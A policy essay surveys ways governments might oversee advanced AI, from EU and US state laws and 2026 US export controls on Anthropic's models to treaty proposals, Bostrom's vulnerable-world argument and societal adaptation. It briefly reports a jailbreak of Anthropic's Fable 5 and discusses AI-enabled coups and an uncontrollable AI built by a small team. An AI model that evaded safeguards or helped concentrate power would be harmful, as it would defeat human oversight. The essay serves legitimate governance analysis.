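The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a "systemic risk". The developer has two weeks to notify the Commission, and can argue that its model is an exception. It must test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, order a model off the market and fine developers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so even a lab with no turnover can be fined up to €15 million.

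The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on criteria such as its abilities or number of users. This gives it a legal means of reaching small labs, which few other regulators have. But the Act largely exempts research before a model reaches the market, so the Commission would probably act after the breakthrough. The Act also doesn't require anyone to get permission before training or releasing a general-purpose model.

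California and New York chose disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report certain safety incidents (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). On March 27, 2026, New York's governor signed amendments that bring the RAISE Act close to California's law. New York's Department of Financial Services will write the detailed rules and enforce them (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The department already supervises banks and insurers, the industries Ball and Ramakrishnan take as their models.

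The amendment (New York State Senate, 2026) sets two levels of duty. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP must publish basic facts about it on release and report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a full safety framework and, every three months, send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The law adds up the revenue of companies under common control, which makes it harder to avoid these extra duties by splitting a firm in two. Ball and Ramakrishnan expected lawmakers to deal with evasion in this way, since banking and labour law already do.

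Revenue is a worse test than spending for small labs that have plenty of money but nothing to sell. Safe Superintelligence, a company started by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised $1 billion in September 2024 with about ten employees and no product. A lab with that much money could afford the chip rental for a 10^26 FLOP run, which is about $140 million. In New York it would have only the lighter duties until it had something to sell, while a $1 billion spending test might cover it in its first year.

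The penalties are low for companies of this size. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists the maximum penalty in New York as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while California's limit is $1 million per violation. A company with $500 million in annual revenue would lose 0.2% of it to a $1 million penalty. The federal government may also challenge the state laws, since a December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to fight state AI laws in court.

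In *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature acknowledged the gap for small developers, finding that models from smaller companies may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk and that the state may then need more legislation. If a small team made a sudden breakthrough, legislators would have to write that legislation afterward.

### The June 2026 controls on Anthropic

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models" after a classified assessment of their hacking abilities. Developers can volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order states that nothing in this part of it authorises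 mandatory licensing.

Because the assessment looks at what a model can do, a 20-person lab's model could qualify as easily as Google's, but the lab would have to come forward. A model dangerous in some other way, such as in designing viruses, would not qualify. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, observed that the order rejects an "FDA for AI" (the FDA is the US drug regulator) while building the test such an agency would need.

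Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mythos 5 was a powerful cybersecurity model, and Fable 5 was a public version with extra safeguards. Anthropic disabled both for everyone to be sure of complying. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. The company had seen a demonstration that turned up only a few minor, already known software flaws, and it found other public models could detect them too.

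The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company in confidence that it needs a licence for certain exports. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the rules allow this. The department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules, and Fable's users receive answers but never see the model's parameters or code. The government might reply that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by distillation. The essay considers that reply weak because the rule about releasing technology to foreigners inside the US exempts finished software, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it.

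The department lifted the controls on June 30. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic promised in return to tell the government about malicious use of its models, search for security problems itself and help write standards for later models. Meanwhile OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a wider launch.

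Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, and gives the full argument in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. No single step created this system, but together the steps let the government set the standard, choose who gets early access and decide when the public can use a model. OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, so its agreement was not really voluntary. The administration reportedly finished the details of its framework in August, but had not published them when the Lawfare analysis appeared on October 13.

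This view extends beyond the administration's opponents. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also described the order as establishing an involuntary licensing system. Just Security, a law and policy site, had argued that courts would quickly block a mandatory permit system with no basis in statute. That may still be right, but no court stopped the controls on Anthropic during the 18 days they lasted, which was long enough to influence another company's launch.

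In effect, the government granted and withdrew permission without most of the earlier steps that Anderljung and colleagues describe. Fable had not violated any public standard. Anthropic itself supports a government power to block unsafe releases, as long as it comes from a transparent statutory process based on technical facts.

The Commerce Department could send a lab of 20 people the same letter it sent Anthropic. The letter might disrupt the smaller lab more, since several of its researchers could be foreign nationals who would lose access to their own model. But the letter to Anthropic restricted who could have the models and did not forbid training. The government was also able to send it only because it already knew about Fable.

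### Capture, entrants and political leverage

A regulator often depends on the companies it regulates for information and expertise, and may end up protecting their interests. Economists call this regulatory capture. Anderljung and colleagues take the risk seriously, perhaps partly because many of them worked for companies that would be regulated. They suggest hiring more AI experts, consulting a wide range of groups, moving officials between posts, and making former officials wait before they take jobs in the industry. Hiring may be the hardest, since leading AI companies pay far more than governments.

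Licensing could also keep new companies out. A post from the think tank AEI warns that it can become a "moat" that protects existing companies from the next generation of innovators. A large company can spread the cost of lawyers and safety tests over billions of dollars in sales, while a start-up can't. The usual proposal is to set the licensing threshold high enough that start-ups never reach it, and Anderljung and colleagues would add subsidies for smaller organisations that do need a licence.

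A high trigger addresses the complaint about start-ups but would miss a small-team breakthrough. Before training, outsiders can't easily tell a harmless start-up from a lab with a dangerous discovery, and the exemption covers both. Lawmakers could base the trigger on dangerous abilities instead, but Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that this would give developers a reason not to look for those abilities, or not to disclose what they find. Mandatory tests by outsiders would reduce this problem, but they would also bring back much of the burden that the exemption was meant to remove.

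The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, is more worried about politicians. If a company can't earn money from a model until the government approves it, officials can demand concessions that have nothing to do with safety. Conner imagines an administration that gives the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and refuses the Democrats. Conner proposes a law that would allow temporary restrictions on a model but require the government to disclose them and let the courts review them. That would make abuse harder to hide, but an administration could still delay a company's launch by weeks while the case was heard.

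### When the state is the developer

Some proposals go further and have a government build advanced AI itself. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence. The main arguments for such a project are that a government can vet staff and guard buildings better than most companies, and that a project with no domestic rivals could pause for safety tests with less risk of being overtaken.

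Foreign rivals would still be a worry. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that other countries would see an American Manhattan Project for AI as a threat and might sabotage it. The project's enormous data centres would be hard to defend, and their visibility would help saboteurs as well as inspectors.

An international project might avoid some of that rivalry. People often call this a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory that European countries founded in 1954, but they use the name for very different plans. In 2023 Lewis Ho and colleagues described a project that would give safety researchers access to large amounts of compute and advanced models. The same year Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a consortium called MAGIC, which would be the world's only institution allowed to develop advanced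 AI.

Unlike CERN, MAGIC would be secretive and exclusive. CERN's founding convention requires it to publish its results or make them generally available. An AI project that followed this rule would make every efficiency gain it found available to small teams.

A government that builds advanced AI itself and licenses the project is checking its own work. The United States tried this with nuclear power through the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted the industry and regulated its safety until Congress broke it up in 1974 and gave the safety work to a separate agency. Secrecy would make a government AI project even harder to oversee, because outside researchers, journalists and most members of Congress would know little about it. Inspectors general and congressional committees with security clearances would have to do most of the checking.

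Many current rules would also stop applying. New York's law covers individuals, companies and other nongovernmental organisations, so a federal agency that trained a model would have no duties under it, although a private contractor still might. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activities of the federal government. The EU Act exempts AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

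The most serious objection to a single state project is the power it would give to whoever controls it. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that people who seize power have always needed the cooperation of many others, including soldiers and officials who might refuse. AI systems that could do their jobs would remove this check, especially if the systems were loyal to one leader or if only a few people had access to the best ones. With several competing companies, no single group has all the most capable systems, and a company that noticed a rival's misconduct could report it. A single project would need other safeguards, such as rules that let several branches of government see how officials use the models.

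Defenders of a state project reply that private control can also concentrate power, and that voters can at least remove a government. That is a fair point about a company far ahead of its rivals, whose executives would answer to no electorate. It is less reassuring if the state project is secret, because voters can't judge a project they don't know about.

Neither kind of project would affect a 20-person lab unless governments also banned everyone else from doing the same work. The obvious way to enforce a ban like MAGIC's is to limit compute, but the lab's 320 rented chips might well be under the limit. A government could try to hire the researchers instead, but it would first have to recognise that their idea was important.

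## The case that a small team could get there first

Some researchers doubt that any official would recognise such an idea in time, or that its inventors would need enough chips for anyone to notice them. Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* makes this case in the most detail. Byrnes works on the safety of future AI that would learn the way a brain does. Few people share his view, and he estimates that more than 95% of people in AI safety and governance expect large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, to develop smoothly into superintelligence. By superintelligence he means AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field.

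### Yudkowsky's basement

The "foom" in Byrnes's title refers to a sudden jump in one AI's abilities. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes Yudkowsky as expecting the jump to take weeks or hours rather than years or decades. By 2011 he was describing "a brain in a box in a basement". *Tracing the steps* describes the scenario as one in which an AI starts very small, improves by rewriting its own source code, and outcompetes the rest of the world.

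Byrnes also thinks a small team could get there first, but his argument doesn't rely on self-improvement. He argues that an AI good enough to do excellent AI research would already be good at almost everything else, so the important step would already have happened. In his scenario, the jump is fast because somebody has found a much better learning algorithm.

### The brain as evidence

The argument begins with the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of nerve cells. Byrnes thinks the units all run more or less the same learning algorithm, which starts from random settings and learns from experience. A similar argument applies to the whole brain, even if he is wrong about the cortex. The instructions for growing a brain have to fit in the human genome, which is rather small, and not much evolution separates people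 from chimpanzees. Yet this one design enabled people to invent farming, science and rockets, none of which had any obvious connection to life on the African savannah.

The cortex runs a compact and very general learning algorithm, and nobody knows how it works. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the cortex's layers do. Byrnes points out that a correct and complete theory would let someone write a program that does everything the cortex does, from vision to founding companies.

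Byrnes also guesses that training such a program would take less than a thousandth of the compute that went into language models in 2022. OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, mostly in that year, so his guess comes to 2 × 10^22 FLOP or less. Ten H100s could do that in about three and a half weeks using a fast, low-precision number format. He expects researchers to use about ten H100s and finish in a couple of weeks.

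The brain is good evidence that an efficient algorithm exists, but much weaker evidence for these numbers, which rest on opinions about the brain's computations that Byrnes doesn't defend in the post. One commenter put a human lifetime of brain activity at roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP, about 15 times as much. Another argued that the brain's advantage lies in its dense long-range connections, which graphics chips reproduce poorly. Even the higher figure is well below any threshold now in law, and about a hundred H100s running at the same speed would reach it in five weeks.

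### A different kind of AI, with little warning

Byrnes's next premise is that language models will not reach superintelligence first. His test of general intelligence is whether an AI could found a company and grow it to $1 billion in yearly revenue with no human help. He thinks language models will never manage this, because their power comes almost entirely from imitating human text, which brings impressive abilities quickly but can't take them beyond what people already know. He says he won't argue for this premise in the post, although the rest of the scenario depends on it.

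A brain-like AI would have to learn more like AlphaZero, which started with no examples of human play and learned games such as Go by playing against itself. Getting such a system to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but Byrnes thinks getting it from there to far beyond any human takes very little more.

He therefore expects a short interval between a system that seems irrelevant and one that is superhuman. He estimates that getting from one to the other would take zero to two years and 0 to 30 person-years of work, which fifteen people could do in two years. By his account, the same step takes millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast based on language models. He thinks the interval would be short because the hard part comes earlier. Until the new method can do things that language models can't, it attracts little money or attention, and whatever stops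 it from becoming superhuman would also stop it from becoming useful. Once researchers understood the main idea, they could look up the details in some 100,000 existing papers on how the brain works.

At the fast end, a single training run could take the system from obscure to superhuman within about a week. Byrnes doubts that the team would release a product beforehand, since its engineers would do better to spend their time improving the system. Most of the rules in force in late 2026 would then not apply to the team, because it would have no large training run, large income or model on the market to trigger them.

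### Would someone have found it already?

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, credits the researcher Paul Christiano with reviving and extending Hanson's side of the old debate in 2018. Byrnes associates Christiano with the most common rebuttal, that if a far better kind of AI were possible, someone would have found it by now, given how much money it would make.

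Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely jump like this. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, a new shape of baseball bat and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. Most of these are weak parallels to AI, because fields such as luggage design did not have billions of dollars a year in research funding. The chain reaction is closer, because it was a simple idea that physicists could not have had until they understood the atom better. But turning that idea into a bomb took one of the largest projects in history.

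He also pointed to the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers that was still unproved when he wrote in 2025, despite a $1 million prize. He argued that a proof can be hard to find without being long or intricate, since many proofs that look elegant in hindsight took a lot of work to discover. A simple principle behind intelligence could have stayed hidden in the same way. Byrnes considers the brain the stronger argument, because it shows that there is something left to find.

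Others expect language models to find the new method themselves. Byrnes doubts it, because he thinks they will remain ordinary research tools, like programming software. If they do find it, he says, the world that follows will be just as dangerous. That may be so, but the discovery would then probably happen inside a megaproject rather than in a small team, because the companies with the most chips can run the most AI researchers.

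A long reply under Byrnes's post makes a better objection than the one attributed to Christiano. The commenter expects people to get a weak, wasteful version of any new method working on an enormous cluster before they build the efficient one. On this view, someone with far more hardware will have automated much of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. The commenter also estimated from AlphaZero's record that reaching a strongly superhuman level takes 30 to 300 times as much compute as reaching a skilled human's level. If that ratio held here, a team that had reached the skilled human level with ten H100s would need 300 to 3,000 of them to reach the superhuman level in the same time, and a cloud provider might well notice a new customer of that size.

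Another commenter argued that evolution works in small steps that each have to be useful, so the brain's algorithm might combine around twenty separate innovations. In that case, researchers who had found only a few would have an AI that was expensive or not very bright. Byrnes answered that a half-finished version would do nothing that language models can't already do, so it wouldn't impress anyone until it was nearly complete. A third commenter added that engineers developed the steam engine gradually, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may find that it doesn't run until the last piece is in.

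Byrnes's answer explains why outsiders might get no warning, but it doesn't show that the remaining innovations would be easy to find, as his figure of 30 person-years requires. Oversight depends heavily on whether the new method would first work on a large cluster or a small one. If it needs a large one, chip records and cloud providers could still reveal who has it.

### What Byrnes would and wouldn't regulate

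If Byrnes is right, most ways of overseeing advanced AI would fail. Once the method is known, he expects tens of thousands of people and organisations around the world to be able to use it. He thinks it would be only marginally helpful for governments to know where all the giant data centres are and what code they run.

Governments would have to act earlier, while researchers are still trying out ideas on toy models and posting the results online. Byrnes calls regulating that research "a hell of an ask" and considers it so unlikely that discussing it is a waste of time. He also worries that campaigns against language models make matters worse, because people trying to replace those models can present their own work as the safer alternative.

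He can imagine one way to slow things down on purpose, in which a group far ahead of everyone else keeps its algorithm secret and uses its lead for safety tests. He thinks this would realistically gain months, not years. His priority is to work out how to make such an AI safe, and how to test it, before anyone knows how to build one.

### A treaty that restricts research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, has drafted a treaty that attempts what Byrnes considers hopeless. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Members could keep running existing AI models. The draft sets these limits, which negotiators could change:

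| What the limit covers | Level | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| New training runs | 10^22 FLOP | The developer submits its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run on site |
| New training runs | 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of existing models | 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Chips in one cluster | 16 H100-equivalents | The owner must keep them in a declared facility under continuous monitoring |

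The ban would start below models that already exist. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

The cluster limit fits the training limits. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. A cluster that size would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so someone with an undeclared cluster could do a small run, but a banned one would be very slow.

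Enforcing the limit would be harder. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with 10,000 chips. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect that finding any with fewer than 100 would be quite difficult. The legal limit is well below the size that inspectors could reliably detect, so they would depend on sales records, interviews with technicians and tips.

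#### Why chips would not be enough

Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they consider it unavoidable here. They use an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year. At that rate, a capability that needs 10^24 FLOP today would need only 10^22 in a little over four years, and nobody would have to report the run. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress at once. A wholly different kind of AI might need so little hardware that the agreement would no longer work.

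The treaty would therefore restrict work that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also cover methods for training across many scattered sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Governments would have to stop people from doing, funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research. Work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal. The drafters want to be able to add other approaches later, and mention brain-inspired AI and mapping the brain's wiring. That could eventually affect Byrnes's field, where he studies brains to make brain-like AI safe.

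To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Member countries would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Inspectors could demand access to a suspicious site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. Approved training runs could use only methods from an official list, so a new technique in one of these runs would show that someone had done forbidden research. If these measures failed, members might act against the offender in self-defence, and the text allows for pre-emptive action.

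Scher and colleagues think that monitoring researchers is feasible because there are so few of them. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that hundreds of people are critical to the most advanced models. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, while at least several million have basic technical knowledge of AI.

These numbers are encouraging if the next discovery comes from the same people as the last one, but less so if it comes from a neuroscientist or an obscure theorist who has never worked for an AI company. The drafters acknowledge that a project on a different kind of AI "might only involve a few researchers and commonly available hardware". Byrnes's example fits that description. Ten H100s running for two weeks would do roughly 10^22 FLOP, about the level at which monitoring starts, and the cluster would be too small to need declaring.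 Only the research restrictions could stop this team, and only if an official knew of it or a member reported it.

The treaty also gives governments powers they could abuse, including surveillance of scientists. Scher and colleagues answer that it would be worse to have no agreement and let perhaps one to ten people end up controlling superintelligence. As safeguards, they suggest narrow legal powers, public reporting and joint control by several countries. Their comparison is persuasive only to readers who already expect superintelligence soon. Anyone else would be accepting the surveillance of researchers to avoid a danger that may never come. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist, and also describe a version that countries could adopt in stages.

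### How governments could lose the option

A government that isn't ready for such a treaty might still want to be able to adopt one later. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, asks what could take that option away. Barnett, who also worked on the treaty, lists fifteen developments in four groups. Governments could lose track of the hardware, training thresholds could stop working, somebody could build a catastrophically dangerous model, or politics could make restraint impossible. Barnett also rates how hard each would be to undo:

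| Could governments undo it? | Developments |
|---|---|
| Yes | Owners defeat chip monitoring; AI companies gain too much influence; states refuse inspections; nobody enforces the rules |
| With difficulty | Existing chips or new chip production become untrackable; training works across many small sites; research restrictions fail; society comes to depend on AI; power spreads among more countries |
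| Almost impossible | Algorithms keep improving; new kinds of AI or heavier use of inference replace large training runs; someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model, releases it, or releases one that can run and copy itself without human help |

Barnett explains the rating for dangerous models by noting that developers keep many copies of a model during training, spread over many chips, and that the largest open-weight models take up only about a terabyte. Nobody can prove to a rival country that every copy is gone. Because running a model takes few chips, governments would also have to watch far smaller clusters than before.

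The main text doesn't argue separately for giving algorithms the same rating, but the reason is probably similar. An algorithm is even smaller than a model, and people can remember it. A government could find and switch off an illegal cluster, but it couldn't remove a more efficient training method that thousands of engineers already know.

Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls between 3-fold and 60-fold a year. At the faster rate, this fall would make up the hundredfold gap between the treaty's two limits on new training runs in just over a year. Barnett thinks oversight based on compute would probably become infeasible if progress continued until one consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model. Byrnes expects the new method to start at roughly that point.

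Barnett recommends measures that would cost relatively little now: tracking chips, keeping chip manufacturing concentrated, developing ways to monitor what chips do, requiring AI companies to report dangerous capabilities, and talking to China. None would slow improvements in algorithms, so the measures would help most with dangers that governments could still partly reverse. They would help governments notice a small-team breakthrough only if the team were in contact with a company that has to report, or needed more chips than Byrnes expects.

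Barnett also warns that restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective once AI systems can do the research themselves. The treaty's interviews and employment checks are based on the assumption that new ideas come from people.

### When the ingredients are everywhere

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom describes an extreme version of the problem. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, or beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Once drawn, it could not be put back, because "we can invent but we cannot un-invent".

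Bostrom's main example is an altered history of nuclear weapons. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Fortunately, a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough.

Szilard would have wanted to keep the discovery secret, but he could hardly have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. If the government then banned nuclear physics, students and professors shut out of their field would wonder about the reason, and some would guess correctly. Confiscating the ingredients would work no better, since glass and batteries are in every home. After a few cities had been destroyed, governments would probably try to confiscate them anyway, using informers, raids on homes and executions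 on the spot, which Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, there is no dependable way to solve global problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade.

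If the weapon is cheap enough, deterrence can't solve the problem. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use it whatever the punishment. In a world of eight billion people, that is over 8,000 attackers. Stopping them would require catching each one during the preparations, which means watching everyone. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send everything to AI systems for analysis. When the software flags something suspicious, an officer looks at the video and can send the police. He estimates that the system would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of the world's economic output.

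If Byrnes is right about hardware, a small team could build advanced AI with gaming graphics cards, much as the bomb-maker uses glass and batteries. A bomb in a kitchen threatens a city only if its maker wants to use it, but a well-meaning team could build an AI that it can't control, so overseers would need to watch more people. Well-meaning researchers are easier to dissuade than terrorists, though, so warnings and ordinary laws might stop many of them.

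#### Liberty and Bostrom's qualifications

The objection from liberty is that this remedy could itself be catastrophic. A state that can stop any small group from preparing an attack can also stop it from organising a strike or an opposition party, and officials would decide what counts as suspicious. Even if the first government used the tags only against mass murder, a later one would inherit them. People might never be able to overthrow a tyranny that had such a system.

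Bostrom doesn't deny this. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks of surveillance because he considers them well known, and he warns readers not to conclude that the arguments against it are weak. In a discussion with a reader about *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, the critic accepted that Bostrom offers a reason in favour of surveillance rather than a final verdict. Bostrom also leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

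Hanson is more sceptical. In a reply on his blog, also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he writes that he has not seen data showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage, whether with bombs, germs or computers. He also cites the legal saying that "bad cases make bad law" and fears that planning around very unlikely extremes will lead to bad policy.

Bostrom accepts that the strength of his case depends on how likely the hypothesis is. Someone who gives Byrnes's scenario a 2% chance has much less reason to accept mass surveillance than someone who expects it. Bostrom also suggests narrower protections against particular dangers. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so nobody else would need to own a DNA synthesis machine. Barnett makes a similar proposal for AI chips, in which small users would rent them through the cloud instead of buying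 their own. Restricting chips this way would be far less intrusive than a camera around everyone's neck, but it protects against a small team only if the team needs more computing power than it can buy in a shop.

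## The case for preparing society rather than blocking access

Supporters of the fourth position expect any dangerous ability to spread within a few years, whatever governments do about chips, companies or research, and would use those years to make the ability less harmful. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls this adaptation, which it defines as reducing the harm expected from a given level of spread. For example, a hospital can adapt to hackers by keeping offline backups, which help it recover whoever the hackers are and whatever tools they use. Bernardi and colleagues see adaptation as a complement to controls on AI development, which they think will become less practical as the number of developers grows.

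### The access effect and the performance effect

Much of this view rests on a simple model by Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. The model starts from the falling cost of training. In 2017, it cost over $1,000 to train a program to classify the photographs in a standard test with 93% accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5, because chips delivered more speed per dollar and better algorithms needed fewer operations.

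In the model, hardware converts the money a developer spends, *i*, into a number of operations, f_h(*i*). Algorithms then convert the operations into performance:

performance = f_a(f_h(*i*))

Both functions improve over time. As a result, a given level of performance costs less each year, so more people can reach it (the access effect). A given budget also buys better performance each year, so the biggest spenders reach levels nobody has reached before (the performance effect).

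Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with three developers and a dangerous "Capability X". Their version uses numbered time steps, so the dates and prices here are invented. Suppose that a large developer spends $1 billion on each model, a small company $10 million and an individual $100,000, and that costs fall tenfold a year.

| January | Cost of a model with X | Who can train one | Large developer's budget, as a multiple of that cost |
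|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $10 billion | Nobody | 0.1 |
| 2028 | $1 billion | The large developer | 1 |
| 2030 | $10 million | The small company too | 100 |
| 2032 | $100,000 | The individual too | 10,000 |

The large developer has X to itself for two years. When the small company catches up in 2030, the large developer can afford 100 times what X requires, and may already have found a more dangerous Capability Y. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz call the time before many others can reproduce a capability the "critical period". Its length depends on how fast costs fall. If they fell threefold a year, the small company would need a little over four years to catch up.

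The illustration assumes that budgets stay constant, that efficiency gains reach everyone equally and that developers can use only the models they train. In practice, rising spending and secrecy widen the largest developers' lead. AI companies' spending rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly at those developers, which also keep their methods secret. OpenAI described GPT-2's design in detail in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023.

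Publishing or stealing a model's parameters has the opposite effect, since other people then get X without training anything. The lead also shrinks when performance on a task approaches its maximum. For example, programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better model hardly helps.

Pilz and colleagues conclude that large developers will usually discover a dangerous ability first, though small, specialised biology models such as AlphaFold may be exceptions. They want governments to watch large developers closely and to prepare everyone else.

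### Toner's adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, used the same pattern to argue against long-term access controls in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She was responding to *Superintelligence Strategy*, which proposed tracking chips, guarding model parameters and building in safeguards to keep dangerous AI from terrorists. She agrees that terrorists will probably try to use AI and that one successful attack could be catastrophic, but thinks permanent restrictions would be ineffective and harmful to freedom.

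A policy can target the frontier of AI or a fixed level of capability. A government that wants to know who is closest to superintelligence can concentrate on the few largest clusters, but one that wants to stop novices from hacking the power grid must watch more people every year. Toner compares the second task to controlling nuclear weapons in a world where a bomb needed less and less uranium. Inspectors could start with enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to investigate anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

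Toner calls the time before an AI ability spreads an "adaptation buffer" and wants to lengthen it. Developers could delay open-weight releases, and better forecasts would let defenders start sooner. In 2025, Toner thought the buffer had already begun for biological threats, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to helping novices make known ones.

### What to do with the time

The first job is early warning. Large developers would test new models for dangerous abilities and tell the government what they find. Some already run uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a task such as making a biological weapon.

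Defenders would then get access before the public. The 2025 conference version of *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* warns that they may also need legal permission. A program that defends a network might have to enter sensitive systems and act without waiting for a person, which creates its own risks. Developers may also have little commercial reason to build defences, so governments might have to pay them to do it.

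In cybersecurity, most of the work is patching, which means writing and installing updates that close known flaws. Toner would add a large training effort for the companies that run critical infrastructure.

Many biological defences don't involve AI. Firms that make DNA to order can check each order for dangerous sequences, so someone with good instructions from an AI still can't get the material. Toner also suggests stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring diseases more widely and developing drugs that work against many viruses.

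Some attacks will succeed anyway, so governments also need plans to respond, such as by restoring services after an economy-wide cyberattack. Toner is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity and offers these measures as a sketch.

### Resilience as ordinary policy

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reached a similar position in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They expect AI to change the economy slowly, because organisations take years to adopt new tools. Attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, so Narayanan and Kapoor rely on resilience to deal with misuse, meaning the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it.

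Their 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, argues that nuclear nonproliferation was enormously expensive but at least partly enforceable, because enriched uranium is hard to do without. Kapoor and Narayanan see no such bottleneck in AI. They don't think chips are one, as supporters of compute oversight would argue, because chip export controls keep dangerous abilities from the public for a few months at most. To gain more time, governments would have to restrict open-weight models, and perhaps research and the movement of researchers.

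Advocates of preparing society cite the early internet as their main precedent. Self-copying programs caused billions of dollars in damage, and 15-year-olds could take down major shopping sites. Companies responded with automated testing, better updates and rewards for people who reported flaws, and nobody had to restrict access to computers. Attackers could also download the automated testing tools, but defenders got more out of them because they knew their own systems better.

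The precedent is reassuring about attacks that a society can survive and learn from, but much less so about an engineered pandemic, where the first failure could kill millions.

Kapoor and Narayanan say governments have neglected resilience because it takes legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies and private organisations, while a president acting alone can restrict a few AI companies. They admit that the US federal government is not known for doing this kind of work well. That is a serious problem for their proposal, because a warning period helps little if the government can't act before it ends.

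### Project Glasswing

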